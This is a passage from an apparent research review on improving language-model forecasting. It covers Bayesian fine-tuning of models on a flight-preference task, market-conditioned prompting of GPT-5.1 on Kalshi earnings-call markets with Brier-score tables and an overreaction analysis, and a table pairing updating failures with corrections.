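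With human users, the trained models did better than the exact Bayesian program. The program assumes that people always choose the flight that best fits their preferences, so one careless choice can make it rule out the right answer. Here again, exact calculation with a wrong likelihood does worse than an approximate method.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained models more closely. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time after training on the program's guesses and 69% after training on correct choices. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. Tsvilodub and colleagues also transferred internal representations of the user's preferences from the model trained on guesses to the one trained on correct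 choices. This improved the second model's choices, but not to the level of the first, so training on guesses had apparently improved both the model's inferences about preferences and its use of them.

These studies tested which flight a model chose, and a model can choose the right flight even if its probabilities are badly wrong. The trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did. None of these studies tested the models on forecasting events, and the trained models had at most 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether Bayesian teaching would improve how a leading AI forecaster responds to news.

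### Treating a market price as the prior

Market-conditioned prompting needs no training. The prompt gives the model a market price and tells it to use the price as a prior, then revise that prior using the evidence. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would mention a given word in its next earnings call. The model received the previous call's transcript and recent news, and made its forecasts a week ahead.

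| Method | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Price included without special instructions | 0.1674 | 0.071 |
| Market-conditioned prompting | 0.1470 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 | 0.065 |
| 70% market price, 30% market-conditioned forecast | 0.1392 | 0.067 |

The instruction clearly helped, but Kim and colleagues scored only final forecasts. The price alone was more accurate than the model, so the instruction could have helped just by keeping the model's forecasts closer to the price.

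Their results do allow a rough check on the size of the revisions. If a forecaster keeps a share k of the model's revision away from the price, the published scores imply

Brier score = 0.1402 − 0.0077k + 0.0145k²

The score is lowest when k is about 0.27, so the best forecast keeps only about a quarter of each revision. The last coefficient is the average squared revision, which corresponds to a typical revision of 12 points. (One sentence in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441 instead of the 0.1402 in its tables, which would raise the best share to about 0.45.)

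This looks like overreaction, and double counting is a plausible cause, since the market price already reflects last quarter's transcript and most of the news. Noise could also be responsible. If the model's forecasts varied by 4 points between runs, removing that noise would raise the best share only to about 0.30. If they varied by 10.5 points, as the results in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* imply for GPT-5.1 with web search, noise would explain the whole shortfall. The variation was probably well below that here, because the documents were fixed and the price was displayed. Repeating each forecast five times would show whether smaller revisions or more averaging would fix the problem.

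### What to change for each kind of failure

The right correction depends on which test the forecaster failed, and a correction for one failure can make another worse.

| Failure | What to change | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Poor opening forecasts | Give the model base rates and recalibrate its first forecasts | Limiting the size of later revisions, which preserves the error |
| Noise between identical runs | Average several runs, including separate searches | Training the model to react less to news |
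| Errors with cards of known strength | Allow more reasoning, or do the calculation in code | Adding more news |
| Coherent updates from wrong likelihoods | Supply past frequencies, such as polling errors | Enforcing Bayes' rule on the same likelihoods |
| Repeated reports counted as new | Group articles by source, with tempering as a fallback | Counting articles as votes |
| Shifts in proportion to the evidence but too large or small | Rescale the shifts in log odds | Rescaling before correcting for errors in the ratings |
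| Shifts unrelated to the strength of the evidence | Improve how the model reads evidence, perhaps through training | Rescaling, which leaves the correlation unchanged |
| Late or missing reactions | Search more often and prompt the model to reconsider | Enlarging every revision |

The researcher should choose any rescaling or tempering coefficient on one set of questions and test it on another. Scoring the old and new versions on the same questions also helps, because Murphy found that differences in question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in performance.

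Even then, a real improvement in updating can be hard to detect in Brier scores. Suppose a change corrects an error of 5 percentage points on questions where the right probability is 50%. The expected Brier score improves by only 0.0025, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher would need about 1,600 independent questions for the improvement to reach twice its standard error. By contrast, the researcher could detect a fall in the event regression's slope from 1.5 to 1 with about 100 well-rated news items.
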